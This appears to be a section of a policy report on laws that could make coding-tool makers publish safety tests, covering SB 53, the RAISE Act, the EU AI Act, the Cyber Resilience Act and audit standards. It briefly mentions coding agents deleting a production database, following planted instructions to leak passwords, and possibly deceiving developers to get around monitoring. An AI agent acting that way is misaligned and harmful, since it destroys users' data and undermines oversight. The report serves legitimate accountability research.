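Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators based on the exact wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. They used evidence published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

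Two team members independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments, which never state what would count as keeping them.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The table shows the indicators most closely related to safety testing, with counts taken from the study's scores for each company.

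| What the company's publications showed | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| A report on the model's capabilities | 16 |
| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming by its own staff | 7 |
| A report on safety evaluations | 5 |
| A report on the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Both of these reports | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

All 16 companies had promised to report capabilities and safety tests in the same document. All of them reported capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only half fulfilled at least one of the two parts of the promise on safety tests, and only two companies fulfilled both. Amazon, for instance, described several kinds of red-teaming but got no point for adversarial testing because it left out the results.

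The rows on red-teaming don't show how many companies tested their models. Companies had promised to do red-teaming but not to publish evidence of it, so a company that didn't get the point may have tested thoroughly without publishing anything. Companies had promised to publish the two kinds of report, so one that published nothing fell short of its commitment, however good its private tests were. A company could still object that its flagship model wasn't powerful enough for the commitments to cover it.

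The study is inconsistent in its scores for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, and it lists Palantir both among the companies with no points and as the only company with full points. Its scores for public reporting add up correctly.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. This difference doesn't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because the first group probably published more to begin with, and the study has no scores from before the commitments. Microsoft scored 73% overall but earned no points for reporting safety evaluations. Its score covers its flagship model, not Copilot.

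### The laws in outline

The next table summarises the main laws that could require a developer to disclose information about a coding tool or the model inside it. "Operations" are the calculations made during training, and their number is a rough measure of a model's size and cost.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Who sees it | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
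| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that make such models | Results of the model's evaluation | Regulators, on request | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Makers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Serious incidents, as well as the above | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Results of catastrophic-risk assessments, if revenue exceeds $500 million; critical incidents | The public; for incidents, the state | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
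| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same | The public; for incidents, the state | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California, SB 813 | Auditors that seek a state designation | Their methods and funding | A state agency and the legislature | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of the designation |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies that sell software products in the EU | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Authorities and affected users | September 2026 | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
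| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Evidence that a court orders | The court and the injured person | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation |

Only the two American transparency laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, directly require a company to publish the results of safety assessments.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

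SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that has trained a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

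The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

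Most coding agent failures are far below this level. PocketOS lost its production database, but nobody has claimed that the damage reached a billion dollars. An agent that follows a planted instruction and leaks the web shop's passwords wouldn't qualify, nor would one that leaves the O'Brien security hole in the code. Helping criminals comes closest, but a ransomware gang that directs each step of an attack provides some human oversight, so even that case may not qualify.

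SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This could exclude a failure that comes mainly from the scaffold, such as an approval prompt that names the wrong file.

OpenAI's reports show that the law has little effect on the reporting of ordinary safety tests for coding agents. The GPT-5.3-Codex card dropped the results on malware requests and prompt injection. It came out five weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law did not require OpenAI to include them.

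The law may have more effect on when reports appear. It requires a report on a model above the threshold by the day of release, and SpaceXAI dated its Grok 4.5 card six days after the launch. This doesn't prove that SpaceXAI was late, because it may have published the required items elsewhere, or the model may not have been above the threshold.

SB 53 lets companies redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic's redaction policy is similar, but the state's Attorney General can sue a large company if its report doesn't comply with SB 53. The penalty applies only to companies above the revenue threshold, and $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just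 over it.

#### Incidents that only the state sees

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly anonymized summary, so programmers may learn that incidents happened but not which companies' models were involved.

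The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 might not have qualified as critical incidents. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It is debatable whether the agents' behaviour fits that description. The public learned about the break-ins mainly because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce them.

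#### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the transparency reports under the two laws as identical. A company that already complies with SB 53 will therefore publish little new information under the RAISE Act.

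New York's law differs from California's mainly in incident reporting and penalties. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

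Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers under the act. This excludes most makers of coding tools, including those that use the model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another).

### California's voluntary auditors

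California's governor signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for the designation. The agency must consider whether an auditor has enough expertise and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

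Developers don't have to hire such an auditor, and if they do, nobody has to publish the findings. The auditors send the state a yearly report on their standards, methods and funding, but it doesn't have to include what they found in any product.

The law could still encourage audits, because a developer who is sued can present an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. It covers AI systems and models of any size, so a finished coding tool could be audited. A programmer would then know that an auditor with recognised skills had examined the tool, but not how often it leaked a password.

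The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. As of March 2026, the proposal also banned auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. If that ban is in the final law, an auditor who finds a serious flaw will need permission to warn the public.

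### What European regulators see

The EU AI Act covers more models than the American laws, but much of what companies must write goes only to regulators. The maker of a general-purpose model must document how it tested the model and the results, and hand this over if the AI Office or a national authority asks. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from this unless the model counts as a systemic risk. The act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the training data, but not of the tests.

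The maker must also give companies that build on its model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits. The act's minimum list of this information includes the model's architecture and acceptable uses, but not its test results. A start-up that builds on a model therefore has no clear right to see the model's prompt injection test results.

The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry systemic risk. Their makers must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026.

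The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies that sign send the AI Office a report with the results of their risk assessment for each model the chapter covers. They have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code also calls for testing models with tools and scaffolding like those in expected use, which is closer to testing a coding agent than testing the model in a plain chat would be. But it concentrates on severe risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control.

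Limited evidence links the Code to greater openness. Wan and colleagues found that its signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly because they published more about things like usage policies. The comparison dates from the Code's first months and can't show whether signing made companies more open or whether they were already more open when they signed.

The AI Act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, education and policing, but not writing ordinary software.

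#### Exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the tool itself. Since 11 September 2026, a company that sells software products in the EU must report a flaw in one of them once it learns that attackers are exploiting it. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours to a national security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users. The act appears to cover coding tools that programmers install, such as Cursor's editor or Claude Code, but it may not cover a tool that runs entirely on the company's servers.

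The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code into a product. The attack on Amazon Q Developer in July 2025 would probably have qualified. The first public advisory came six days after the altered version was released. Under the new rules, Amazon would have had one day from learning of the attack to warn the authorities.

The duty would have applied to Cursor's flaw on Windows only if attackers were using the flaw. From December 2027, the act will also require companies to disclose flaws publicly once they have fixed them, and to test their products' security regularly. Their test reports will be part of the technical file, which authorities can request but customers can't.

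#### Evidence in court

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for harm from a defective program. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, which could include unpublished test results. If the maker refuses, the court may presume the product was defective.

This route covers few cases involving coding tools, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A student whose agent deletes her family photographs may have a case, but a company like PocketOS doesn't. Even if a claim succeeds, the test results may stay confidential, because the directive lets judges protect trade secrets.

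### Three companies under the same laws

The next table applies these laws to three kinds of company that sell coding tools in California, New York and the EU.

| Law | Large frontier developer with its own agent | Start-up that rents a model | Company that further trains an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | Publishes catastrophic-risk results for the model | No duty | No duty, unless its own training is on a frontier scale |
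| EU AI Act | Gives regulators evaluation results; may have to publish a summary if it signed the Code | No duty to report model tests | Documents its changes if they used more than a third of the original model's computing power |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports exploited flaws in the tool | The same | The same |
| Product Liability Directive | Hands over evidence if a court orders it | The same | The same |
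| SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty to have an audit | The same | The same |
| **Duty to publish safety tests of the coding tool** | **None** | **None** | **None** |

Anthropic is an example of the first kind of company. Its published tests of Claude Code's auto mode are much more useful to a programmer than anything the laws in the table require, and it could stop publishing them without breaking any of those laws.

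The start-up has the fewest duties, although it chooses the default permissions and writes the instructions that the model receives. Its supplier's published report covers catastrophic risks from the model, but nobody has to report on the combination of model, permissions and instructions that customers use. Even the Cyber Resilience Act gives the start-up some relief, because small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

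The third case is the hardest to classify. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the maker of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor reported using about three times the base model's computing power for Composer 2 and nearly six times for Composer 2.5, both far above that threshold. Cursor would therefore count as the maker of a general-purpose model in the EU, provided that it and the Commission count computing power in the same way.

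SB 53, by contrast, counts later training toward a model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer as a company that has itself used the required amount. A company that trains someone else's giant model for a few days therefore probably doesn't qualify. Cursor's own training reportedly made up 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5. That share would reach the required 10^26 operations only if the total were at least about 1.2 × 10^26, and the total can't be calculated from the percentage alone.

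### Standards that could fill the gap

A law that requires a test has to describe it, and official standards bodies have not yet agreed on a description for coding agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agents in general. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing them, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. NIST has also been drafting security controls for AI systems, including agents. This work could produce a common method for testing agents for vulnerability to prompt injection, but NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a company could use the method without publishing the result.

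ISO/IEC 42001 has been available since December 2023, and companies can get certified to it, but it sets no maximum failure rate for agents and doesn't require companies to publish their agents' failure rates.

AIUC-1 is closer to what programmers need. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private firm that also works on insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025 as a standard for agents. Certification involves a policy review and technical tests, which must be repeated at least every quarter, a schedule that suits products that change quickly. An insurer has a financial reason to want accurate tests, but a firm that earns money from certification also has a reason to keep its customers. The public usually sees the certificate but not the failure rates from the tests.

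Any of the three could become more useful if a large buyer or a regulator required the results along with the certificate.

### The case for and against a duty aimed at tools

Lawmakers could require the makers of coding tools to test the finished product and publish the results. The best argument for this is that existing laws cover the model, while most programmers use a model inside a coding tool. GLM-5.3, for example, caused harm far more often in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, and no report on the model alone would show that difference.

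Voluntary promises also have a poor record of getting safety evaluations published. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics they studied, and suggest that governments consider intervening. The California legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53, finding that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

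The cost of complying is a serious objection to a duty to publish. Homewood and colleagues discuss it for outside reviews of safety frameworks, which have some fixed costs that may be too high for small companies. Testing a coding tool also has fixed costs, because someone has to build the test environment and write the attacks. A three-person start-up would pay almost as much for this as Microsoft. If the duty drove small companies out, programmers would have fewer tools to choose from, and those left wouldn't necessarily be safer.

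Outside testers can also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. This is a reason to vet testers carefully and control what they can copy, but it has little bearing on whether a company should publish a failure rate from its own tests.

A premature standard might be worse than none. If a law named a fixed set of attacks, developers would train their tools to resist that set, and scores would rise faster than safety. If it let developers choose the test, some would choose an easy one. A law that required companies to publish any tests they ran, but didn't require them to run any, would reward those that stopped testing.

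These objections apply more to a detailed law than to a short one. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state precisely what counts as keeping them, fit each company's role in the supply chain, and let the public check whether they are kept. For coding tools, that could mean requiring companies to test every year for prompt injection and destructive actions at the default settings, and to publish the number of runs and failures and a description of the attacks. Companies could keep the exact wording of the attacks private. Homewood and colleagues suggest a similar division for framework reviews. Even in their most comprehensive option, the company publishes only a summary and shares the details privately with key stakeholders.

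Customers could use such results to track one tool from year to year, but not to rank it against others. The duty would also require a company that had never tested its product to start testing it.

The duty would also need a different threshold from those in SB 53 and the AI Act, which are based on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is a reasonable sign of a model's capability, but a start-up can put a rented model with full shell access on a million computers without training anything. The number of users would be a better threshold, and would exempt a three-person company until many people used its product. The company that sets the default permissions would run the tests, and the law could require its model supplier to hand over existing results.
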